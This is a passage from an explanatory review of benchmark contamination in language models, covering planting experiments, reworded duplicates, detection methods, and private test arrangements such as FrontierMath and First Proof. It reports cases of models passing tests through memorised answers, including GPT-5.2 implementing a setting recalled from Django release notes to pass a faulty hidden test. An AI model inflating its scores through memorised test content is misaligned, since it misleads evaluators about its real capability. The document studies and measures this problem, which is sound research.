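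Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because of the copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. GPT-5.5 moved ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 when Datacurve's benchmark replaced SWE-Bench Pro. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the change in ranking cannot be attributed to copying alone.

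Models can now score highly on these tasks without looking up the answer. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues tested models on 642 repaired or retained tasks without access to the web or the later project history, and Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%. Blocking this access cannot remove anything the model remembers from training.

### Planting test questions in the training data

To measure the effect of a leak in training, researchers need two models that differ only in whether they saw the test. Bordt and colleagues trained such models from scratch, with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They scattered multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks through the training text, repeating some 4 times and others up to 144 times, and kept 10,000 questions out for comparison.

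Each model in the table was trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. Researchers call this amount *one Chinchilla*, after the model whose developers recommended it.

| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 93% | 96% |
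| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

Very little leaked text was enough to raise scores. For the 774-million-parameter model, one copy of 10,000 questions would make up about 0.003% of the training text.

Larger models gained more from the same exposure to test items. When all the models trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies of each item raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20. Training on more text reduced the gain. Twelve copies gave the smallest model an 18-point advantage when it trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, but no detectable advantage at fifteen times that optimal amount.

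Bordt and colleagues then put all the copies near the start of training to see how long the effect lasted. After further training on about five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of new text, the smallest model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of adding new text, part of the advantage remained. Forgetting therefore depends on new text, so a developer who reuses a small dataset many times cannot rely on it to remove the advantage.

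The gain from leaked test items also faded in a larger model. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four copies of four benchmarks. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then continued its normal training for 13% of the remaining steps, and 87% of the gain disappeared. An advantage of about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

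Part of the explanation is *weight decay*, a common training technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. It multiplies the direct contribution of an earlier step by

(1 − *γλ*) each time

where *γ* is the learning rate and *λ* the strength of the decay. With typical values of 0.0003 and 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of what was there. After 100,000 steps, about 5% is left. The models in the experiments forgot faster than this, so weight decay gives a rough upper limit on how long a leak lasts. By this estimate, OLMo-7B had lost what it saw in the first 40% of its training, but Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta, had lost only the first 10%. Leaks in the remaining 90% could still have left a trace.

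### When the model has to write out a solution

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) included whole solutions in the training text because producing an answer is harder than choosing between options. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems and their solutions. Up to 10 copies made almost no difference to the score, but it rose sharply at around 100 copies.

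This threshold is far higher than in the multiple-choice experiments, where four copies added 11 points for a model of almost the same size. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly with only a slight preference for the right option, but to reproduce a memorised solution it must get every token right. With a 99% chance of continuing correctly at each step, it will complete a 200-token solution only 13% of the time, compared with 82% of the time if that chance is 99.9%.

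The contaminated models had not learned any mathematics from the test problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test. Scores also fell when the models chose tokens more randomly. At the standard randomness setting, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong token often derailed a memorised solution.

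Further training on MATH's practice problems made the test solutions more predictable for models previously trained on fewer than 10 copies of them, and less predictable for models trained on more. The heavily contaminated models were learning some mathematics but forgetting the solutions they had memorised. A developer who saw only the drop in predictability might wrongly conclude that the further training had harmed the model.

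Schaeffer and colleagues also report that including a single copy of the test text in the training data made the models predict that text better than unlimited training on clean text could. They measured this by the probability a model gives to each word of the official solution, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. The comparison with unlimited training also extrapolates a trend in very small models far beyond the range they tested.

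A leading model might need fewer copies than these experiments suggest. It can reason in its own words instead of reciting the official solution, so remembering a final answer such as "12.5 ml" may be enough to lead it to the right result.

### Reworded items

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and a 1% sample of its initial training text. For each test item, software found the passages closest in meaning, and a language model judged whether they were semantic duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

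The MBPP result is convincing but not surprising, since any large collection of code will include functions that flatten a list. The CodeForces figure is less certain. It may be too high, because the judging model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in a manual check. A stronger model then reviewed the accepted pairs, but even if it removed nine-tenths of these errors, a problem with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would still have a 42% chance of at least one false match. The figure may also be too low, because the judge missed some real duplicates and the search covered only 1% of the initial training text.

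Specialised items may be less likely to leak. The search found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles told as stories, and easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates than harder ones.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave Olmo 3 extra training on duplicates of half of each benchmark's items, then tested it on both halves:

| Benchmark and training | Before | Half with duplicates | Other half |
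|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66% | 88% | 87% |
| MuSR, reworded | 66% | 86–88% | 86–88% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46% | 63% | 49% |
| MBPP, reworded | 46% | 55% | 54% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 37% | 48% | 43% |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | 37% | 28–39% | 28–37% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points even on puzzles for which it had seen no duplicate. Training on merely similar text had little effect. The model's score on another set of detective puzzles stayed flat, perhaps because it had learned MuSR's particular format. But that score was close to guessing throughout, so a real improvement might not have shown up.

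The MBPP result looks more like ordinary learning, because training on reworded exercises also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%. On ZebraLogic, rewording the puzzles removed most of the benefit, and one combination of changes made the model worse. The effect of soft contamination varies between benchmarks, and three benchmarks are too few to predict which others will be vulnerable.

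The simple formula uses the score on unleaked items as the true score, so it fails when the benefit of leakage spreads to those items. After training on reworded MuSR puzzles, Olmo 3 scored about 86% on both the leaked and unleaked halves. Comparing them would show no inflation, although both scores had risen by 20 points.

The researchers also tested what they considered a realistic amount of exposure. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR puzzles. After ten passes through the data, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR puzzles than models trained without the duplicates.

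That amount is realistic for basic programming exercises, but probably not for MuSR. The puzzles made up 5% of the experiment's training data, whereas the search of Olmo 3's actual data had found none. Olmo's advantage on unseen puzzles appeared only late, and partly because the comparison model got worse. The two Qwen models had a clear advantage after five passes. The experiment is good evidence that reworded items can raise scores on unseen ones, but it doesn't justify subtracting 10 points from any other model's score.

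### Why the same leak can matter a great deal or not at all

*The Contamination Paradox* explains the conflicting results by how much a model can memorise and how much memorising the test would reduce its overall prediction error. Models with more parameters can memorise more. The reduction in error depends on the test's share of the training text, which the paper calls the *dose*.

The share of training data that test questions take up varies widely between models. Ten thousand questions take up about half a million tokens, which is 0.003% of the 15.5 billion tokens that Bordt and colleagues used to train their 774-million-parameter model. The share would be about a thousand times smaller in the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 70B, and that model would gain almost nothing by storing the questions.

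Leaked test items also tend to raise scores more when they appear late in training. Four copies made up a minute share of the text OLMo-7B had been trained on, yet they raised its accuracy by 17 points because Bordt and colleagues tested it immediately afterwards. Developers usually finish training with smaller, carefully chosen datasets, and little new text follows to overwrite what the model learned from them. A copy of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's final training stage is therefore more worrying than the same copy on a web page used early in training.

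These findings carry over to leading models only in part. The largest model in the planting experiments has 9 billion parameters, and leading models are probably much larger. Greater size should make them better at memorising. It also slows forgetting, since OLMo-7B needed about six times as much new text to forget as a model one-sixth its size. Leading models are trained on far more text, but they may still not forget everything. Bordt's small models had done so by five Chinchillas, which for a model of 405 billion parameters would be about 40 trillion tokens, so the largest models may never reach that point.

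A few copies of test items in the early training text probably add little to a leading model's score, while copies or close equivalents in the final stages of training could add several points or more. Researchers can measure the effect of answers found during the test without extrapolating from small models, by blocking the source and running a leading model again. In Cursor's tests, this lowered the scores of newer Claude models more than those of older ones.

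## How contamination is detected

In most of the experiments above, researchers knew what had leaked because they had planted it themselves or could search open training data. Developers of leading models keep their training data secret, so an outside auditor has to infer a leak from the model's behaviour. Most methods address only whether the model saw the test, not how much that raised its score.

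| Method | What the auditor needs | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for overlapping text | The training data | Exposure |
| Token-probability tests | The probability the model gives to each token | Exposure |
| Preference for the published order | The same probabilities, and a test whose order is arbitrary | Exposure |
| Prompting for recall | Ordinary access to the model | Exposure |
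| Agreement with wrong answers | The model's answers and a list of faulty keys | Exposure |
| Newly written equivalents | Ordinary access and a second set of items | A raised score |

### Searching the training data

Developers usually search the training data for *n-grams* (runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens) and flag any document that shares a long enough one with a test item. This finds exact copies quickly, but it misses reworded ones and flags harmless text. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. Any training data that includes Wikipedia will overlap with SQuAD, even if none of the questions leaked.

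To find reworded copies, researchers convert each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search of Olmo 3's training data used this method. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), another version of that study, reports that eight high-end processors took about two days to convert 260 gigabytes of text. The researchers found duplicates for 76% of the CodeForces problems when they checked the 100 closest matches to each problem, but for only 28% when they checked the single closest match. A published contamination rate is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know how many matches were checked.

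For most leading models, only the developer has the training data and can search it for test questions. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic searched that model's training data and found most of the question-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts. The search proved that the model had been exposed to the test, but it did not show whether the model's score was too high.

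### Token probabilities

Training raises the probability a model gives to its training text, so unusually high probabilities may mean that a test item leaked into the training data. *Min-K%* averages the log probabilities of only the least likely K% of tokens in an item, because almost any model can predict the easy ones. Suppose an item has 100 tokens and K is 5. If the model has never seen the item, the five least likely tokens might each have a probability of 0.1%, which gives an average natural logarithm of −6.9. If it has seen the item, they might each have a probability of 5%, which raises the average to −3.0. The auditor flags items whose average is above a threshold.

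However, some text is predictable even to models that never trained on it, so a standard contract clause can score higher than an odd sentence that the model did train on. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) measured how well several methods separate datasets that 11 open models had seen from datasets that appeared later. They used the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and Min-K% reached 0.60. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the unseen datasets, Min-K% caught only 13% of the seen ones.

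A method called CoDeC did much better, with an AUC of 0.96. It places other items from the same dataset before each test item and measures whether the model becomes more or less confident. These examples usually help with unfamiliar material because they reveal its format and vocabulary, but they add little to memorised material and can disrupt the model's recall. The contamination score is the share of items on which confidence falls. Lau and colleagues' own method applies the same idea without using probabilities. It checks only whether the model's best guess for selected tokens changes, and it reached an AUC of 0.95. Both figures may be too high because the seen and unseen datasets also differed in age and subject.

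Detection methods do worse in conditions closer to a real audit. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) applied three methods to 25 models. Of 335 outcomes, 201 (60%) were correct, with inconclusive results counted as failures. CoDeC gave almost the same score to the training and test portions of a dataset when the model had seen only the training portion. Developers may legitimately train on a benchmark's training portion, so an auditor can't tell from a high CoDeC score whether the test questions leaked too.

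The second method, LLM Dataset Inference, combines many weak probability signals and compares the suspect set with a similar set that the model has not seen. With a good comparison set, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. But it wrongly indicated that three versions of the open model OLMo 2 had trained on the practice questions of MMLU and DROP, probably because those questions differ in style or difficulty from the test questions used for comparison. In that trial of 18 cases, LLM Dataset Inference was right in 12 and CoDeC in 9, while always answering "not trained on it" would have been right in 15.

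The third method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, uses a model to write the comparison set. With 2,000 documents per dataset, more than many benchmarks contain, the generated text was so easy to distinguish from the real text that this difference hid any sign of memorisation. The method was right in 12 of 32 cases, and in 23 of 32 when the generator could learn from nearly the whole source.

Contamination is hard to detect partly because developers usually train on each text only once, as *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, so a single item leaves a faint trace. Later training can obscure that trace further. In experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), reported in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, most detectors performed near chance on contaminated reasoning models.

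Even a strong signal does not prove that a model trained on a dataset. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, point out that an accuser must also show how rarely the method flags a model that did not train on the data. That would require a copy of the same model trained without the data, and retraining a large model for this purpose is too expensive. They do accept verbatim reproduction of the data and tests based on random strings planted in it beforehand as sound evidence.

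Contamination is also harder to detect in leading models, because their developers mostly withhold token probabilities. Lau and colleagues tried their method on five such models, using at most 3,200 queries per evaluation. It failed on Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replied as assistants 93% of the time instead of continuing the text. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that the models had very probably seen scored about the same as material from 2026. MMLU, which has been public for years, scored no higher than the recent material on any of the five. Strong models already predict familiar text so well without added context that adding it makes little difference, so these results are not evidence that the models are uncontaminated.

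### Preference for the published order

The items in most tests have no natural order. A model that has never seen the file should find the published order no more probable than a shuffled one, whereas a model that trained on the file may have memorised the sequence. Oren and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. If *m* is the number of shuffled versions and *k* the number that the model finds more probable than the published one, then

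*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the original order, *p* is 0.01. A clean model would produce a result that extreme only once in a hundred tests. Oren and colleagues also developed a version of the test that splits the file into pieces, compares the orders within each piece and combines the results. This version can produce far smaller *p*-values without millions of shuffles.

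They tried it on a model of 1.4 billion parameters after planting ten test sets in its training text. The method missed the three sets that appeared once (*p*-values between 0.16 and 0.48) and detected the seven that appeared at least ten times (*p* below one in ten billion). In a follow-up, detection became reliable at around four copies. Four copies added 6 to 16 points to multiple-choice scores in the planting experiments of the previous section, so a leak can inflate scores considerably before this test reliably detects it.

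The method's great advantage is that its false-alarm rate is known, but only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues suspect that the order is not arbitrary in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files, because the test flagged them even for models that could not have seen MMLU. Across five public models and eight benchmarks, they found little evidence of contamination. The clearest result was a *p*-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions. The usual correction for 38 results lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/38, or 0.0013, so even this result is barely significant.

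*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to several open models and flagged a number of multilingual datasets, including XQUAD. The XQUAD result may be a false positive. XQUAD asks several questions about each passage, and if the file keeps them together, an uncontaminated model might also assign a higher probability to the published order. The test also cannot detect items that the developer shuffled before training, reworded copies, or a few questions quoted on a web page.

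### Prompting for recall

An auditor without access to probabilities can give the model the start of an item and see whether it produces the rest. Exact reproduction of a long, unusual passage is hard to explain without exposure, but failure to reproduce it is much weaker evidence that the model has not seen it. Lau and colleagues gave models 50 tokens of a document and measured how much of the next 50 they reproduced correctly. As a test of exposure, this had an AUC of only 0.73, partly because models can rarely reproduce ordinary prose that appeared just once in their training data.

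Short gaps are even less informative, because a capable model can often fill them from context. For example, a model can complete "15 mg per ___" with "kilogram" just by knowing how doctors express doses. *Language model benchmarks widely 'contaminated', study finds* (Knowles, 2026) describes a test in which the software company NE2NE asked 17 models to supply missing words from 18 benchmarks and reported a contamination rate of 57.3%. The article mentions no comparison with unseen questions, and without one nobody can tell how much of the 57.3% comes from models filling gaps from context.

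OpenAI carried out a more searching probe of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, alongside its audit of the faulty tests. For each problem, GPT-5 received the official fix, the description and the tests, and then questioned another model over 15 turns, changing its approach according to the replies. The models under questioning were the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One automatic judge rated how much each reply gave away, and a second checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer itself. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples they published. All three models reproduced some of the solutions or task text, but the examples differ in strength:

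- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a problem's identifier. It described the bug, in which a check on usernames lets through a trailing line break, and gave the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change. Nothing in the prompt could have suggested these details.
- **GPT-5.2** received an identifier and a hint that the software should not query its database when the username is missing. It produced the two lines of the official fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name. As written, its version would reject some valid logins.
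- **Claude Opus 4.5** named the right file and method, and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. However, the fix consisted of deleting those lines. They were part of the project's old code, which a model can read during the test anyway, and the prompt had already described what the fix was meant to stop.

The published account gives no rate of recall for any model. A questioner who knows the answer and has 15 attempts at each of 500 problems can establish that some recall exists, but a few selected examples cannot show whether it affects 2% or 50% of the problems. Recall also does not show how much a model's score is inflated, since the model may remember a fix that it could have written without help. OpenAI also ran its contamination checks on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete official fix word for word.

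Anthropic tried to estimate how memorisation affected Mythos Preview's results on SWE-bench. A Claude model compared each solution with the official fix and estimated the probability that the solution was memorised, disregarding similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then recalculated the results, excluding suspicious solutions at increasingly strict thresholds, and Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead throughout. This is reassuring, but the check would miss a solution that expresses a remembered idea in new code.

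### How a remembered detail passes a faulty test

The best evidence in OpenAI's investigation came from faults in the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 almost impossible problems, including one from the web framework Django. The hidden tests for that problem require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added the setting in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and the model then implemented it.

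Passing a task like this is much stronger evidence of exposure than passing a sound one. Suppose a model that has never seen the fix would guess the hidden name 2% of the time, and a model that remembers the fix would pass 80% of the time. A pass is 40 times as likely with exposure as without. On a sound task, the first model might pass 80% of the time and the second 95%, making a pass only about 1.2 times as likely with exposure.

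The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so they contributed at most 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. The model may have deserved some of those points, because a fair test might have accepted the solution it would have written without relying on memory. But the comparison between models is still unfair, because an equally skilled model that had never read Django's release notes would write a working solution and get no credit for it.

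### Agreement with wrong answers

Faulty answer keys can expose a leak in a similar way. Any good model may give the correct answer to the syrup question, 12.5 ml, but if the key mistakenly lists 8.3 ml, a model that also answers 8.3 ml has probably seen the key. The evidence is weaker if the key lists 2.5 ml, because a model could make that mistake on its own.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this reasoning to seven benchmarks and 114 models. They looked for items on which stronger models were *less* likely to choose the keyed answer. GPT-5.4, drawing on several strong models' opinions, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys. Land and Bikel then checked which models agreed with the suspicious keys. Four of the benchmarks test *reward models*, which score other models' responses to provide feedback for their training.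 One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the detected wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers.

Wrongly flagged items are too few to explain the gap. About a fifth of all the items they flagged had acceptable keys. Even if Skywork's model matched all of those keys, it would still have to match nearly three-quarters of the others to reach 78%.

Contamination is one explanation, since Skywork's developers trained the model on 40 million pairs of responses from public collections, and the benchmarks draw on some of the same kinds of sources. Another is that the developers used these benchmarks to tune their synthetic data or choose between versions of the model, which can fit a model to the benchmarks' patterns without training it on any of their items. The model may also have learned the same flawed rule that produced the labels. In RM-Bench, for example,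 some pairs set a short preferred response against a detailed rejected one, so a model that favours short responses would agree with many incorrect labels. But other reward models should then show the same effect, and they don't. Skywork has not released the training data, so outsiders can't determine which explanation is correct, and Land and Bikel describe the result as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

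The same comparison can help to show that a model has not memorised a test. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) corrected the labels in a long-standing public test in which a model decides which meaning of a word a sentence uses. The paper reasoned that a model repeating the old labels from memory would do worse on the changed items. The leading models' answers matched the corrections, which points to competence. Similarly, all seven models gained points when Alibaba's team repaired *Humanity's Last Exam*, so they were probably not repeating its old answer keys on any large scale. This kind of check depends on the corrections being right, and a model that helped to write them would naturally match them.

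### Newly written equivalents

Of these methods, only comparing a model's scores on old items with its scores on new items of the same kind measures inflation directly. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Scale AI built in 2024 to check scores on GSM8K, the public set of school mathematics problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two sets were matched. People wrote the new problems without help from a model, working from three GSM8K examples and aiming for a specified number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and Scale AI removed any problem on which the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 reached the final set.

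The researchers then checked that the new set was not simply harder. People trying to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under time pressure, they solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones. Two models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to drop more, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation in the drops. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop did not mean that a model could only repeat memorised answers.

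A fresh test set has to resemble the old one closely, so it can fail to reveal score inflation that extends to unseen items of the same style, as happened when Olmo 3 was trained on MuSR puzzles.

### What a clean result can rule out

Small audits miss small leaks. Suppose an auditor compares 200 old items with 200 new ones, and the model gets about 60% of each right. The standard error of the difference is

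√( 0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 200 ) = √0.0024 ≈ 0.049

or about 5 points. The gap has to reach nearly 10 points before it is statistically significant. If the leak has really added 5 points, the auditor has less than a one-in-five chance of finding a significant difference. Earlier, a leak of 20% of the items raised a score from 60% to 67%. This audit would miss that leak about 70% of the time.

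| Items in each set | Standard error | Inflation the audit would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.9 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 3.1 points | 9 points |
| 1,200 | 2.0 points | 6 points |
| 1,500 | 1.8 points | 5 points |

GSM1k had roughly as many items as the third row, so it could detect the largest drops but might easily have missed score inflation of 2 or 3 points in a leading model. Writing each new item as a variant of an old one improves precision, just as giving two models the same items does. If scores on the paired items have a correlation of 0.5, the 4.9 points in the first row fall to 3.5.

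Anthropic found CharXiv in its training data, so it changed the question or image in 100 items. Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored slightly higher on the altered versions, which is evidence against a large effect from contamination. But with 100 items and scores near 90%, the standard error would be about 3 points, so contamination could still have inflated scores by a few points. Anthropic also found many images from MMMU-Pro, another test with pictures, in its training data. It could not easily write variants of equal difficulty, so it left the MMMU-Pro score out of its report.

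Tests for exposure have the same problem. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how many items an auditor must check. Let *α* be the share of items that leaked, and let *e* be the average difference in a detector's score between seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detection with a 5% rate of false alarms, the number of items is roughly

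*m* = ( 2.49 / (*αe*) )²

With a moderately good detector (*e* = 0.5) and 300 items, the auditor could expect to find a leak only if it covered at least 29% of the test. Finding a leak of 5% would take about 9,900 items, far more than most expert-labelled datasets contain. These figures are only a guide, because in Shihab and colleagues' own trials the formula failed in all nine cases where it gave a small sample size.

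The value of *e* also depends on what leaked. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies of each of 200 reading questions. Exact copies left the clearest trace, and paraphrases left a fainter one. When they trained it on only the answers, the apparent signal came from a general drift in the model's scores. A dosing table that gives the answer, 12.5 ml, could therefore help a model with the syrup question without leaving a trace that such a detector could find.

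## Keeping test items private

Because detectors miss many leaks, some organisers try to prevent them by restricting access to test items. Publishing a test openly has become riskier. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have had only the first stage of training, could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were missing from their input. Giving no credit for these items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the ranking.

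### Who can still see the items

| Arrangement | Who can see the items |
|---|---|
| Published with a canary string | Everyone, including search agents and developers who do not filter for the string |
| Published behind a password | Anyone who unlocks the file, and anyone who receives an unlocked copy |
| Part public, part private | Everyone for the public part; writers, reviewers, organisers and providers of tested models for the private part |
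| Held by an independent evaluator | Writers, reviewers, the evaluator's staff, sometimes a funder, and providers of tested models |
| Used once, then published | Writers, reviewers and organisers at first, providers during the test, and then everyone |

A *canary string* is a unique marker that organisers put in every test file so that developers can find the file in their training data and remove it. After finding leaks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended strict filtering for these strings and password protection for posted datasets. A password stops programs that automatically collect web text. A canary string doesn't stop a search agent from reading a marked page during a test, and people who quote the syrup question on a forum will probably leave the string out.

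Canary strings also depend on developers' honesty. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French and English models, points out that when training data is secret, outsiders have to trust developers to keep test items out of it. Its team deliberately trained a model on test items to see what breaking that trust would look like. The model scored about as well as leading models, so a developer who ignored canary strings might not stand out.

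Even if an evaluator keeps test items private, it has to send the questions to a model's developer to run the model on the developer's servers. The evaluator keeps the answer key, but the company could have its own experts work out the answers. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) turned off data sharing when they tried unpublished mathematics problems on commercial models, but noted that Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. Some services offer *zero data retention*, a promise not to store what users send, but outsiders cannot easily check that the promise is kept. An evaluator can avoid the problem only with models whose weights it can download and run on its own machines.

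FrontierMath's hardest problems have been exposed in this way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes how staff entered all 48 private problems into the web apps of three companies' models, including OpenAI's. Epoch withholds 20 of those problems from OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any company extracted the problems, but Epoch can no longer be sure that they are unknown to outsiders.

### Who owns FrontierMath

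Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, and many people assumed that only Epoch could see the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25.2%. No earlier model had scored above 2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support that day, in a footnote to its paper.

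The full terms came out in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and has their statements and solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50 for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

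Critics first objected to the secrecy. The LessWrong discussion post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and written problems without knowing who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied there that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

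Several commenters replied that a ban on training was not enough, because a developer can also use a test to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score would typically be almost 4 points above the average. Running the test again would remove some of that lead, but not any part that came from a lucky fit to these particular problems. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o3.

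The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the holdout an illusion because OpenAI would own the problem statements and could pay other mathematicians to solve them, while its competitors had no chance to prepare in this way. He has a point, since OpenAI could afford the work. If each problem took a specialist 20 hours at $100 an hour, solving all 50 would cost $100,000. Romer also expected OpenAI to block an independent test of o3, but Epoch has since tested later OpenAI models and published separate results for the held-out problems.

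Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the terms of access as they stood shortly before the repair of June 2026, along with one model's results:

| Private problems | What OpenAI has | GPT-5.4 Pro, solutions held by OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290) | All statements, 237 solutions | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 (48) | 28 statements with solutions | 25% | 55% |

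These terms are stricter for Tier 4, where OpenAI does not receive even the statements of the held-out problems. Epoch AI states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the repaired version, and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement.

Neither gap in the table is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 18% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 50% of the others, which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes as "no evidence of over-fitting". That is correct, but the check is weak. On Tiers 1–3, the standard error of the gap is about 7.6 points, so the holdout can reliably detect only an advantage of about 21 points or more. On Tier 4, the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage on the rest. Epoch could test this by checking whether models from companies without access to the problems show the same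 gap, which would mean the problems differ in difficulty.

By September 2026 the question mattered less for Tier 4, at least for the best model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 private problems left after the repair. If the test covered all 41, prior access cannot explain the score, because OpenAI had not been given those problems.

### First Proof and the one-use test

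First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses each problem only once, so it does not need to keep them secret for long. Contributors supply problems they have solved in their own research but not yet published. In the trial round of February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions alongside encrypted answers, and planned to release the answers a week later. AI systems together solved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. However, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much people had helped the systems.

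They therefore ran the next round themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Contributors promised not to show their problems to any AI system, except under zero data retention, and not to work for AI companies from March to September.
2. In late April, they tried the problems on leading public models with zero data retention. The organisers discarded two problems whose answers followed quickly from published results. None of the models solved any of the ten problems finally chosen.
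3. An expert checked each contributor's proof.
4. Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran four AI systems, each with 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help.
5. About 30 specialists marked the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. Each solution had two or three referees, and passed if it needed at most minor revisions.
6. On 10 June, the organisers published the problems, proofs, AI solutions, logs and referees' reports.

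The systems solved seven problems between them. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system solved six. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives "six or seven", and First Proof's later figures imply seven. The counts may differ because one solution was on the border between minor and major revisions.

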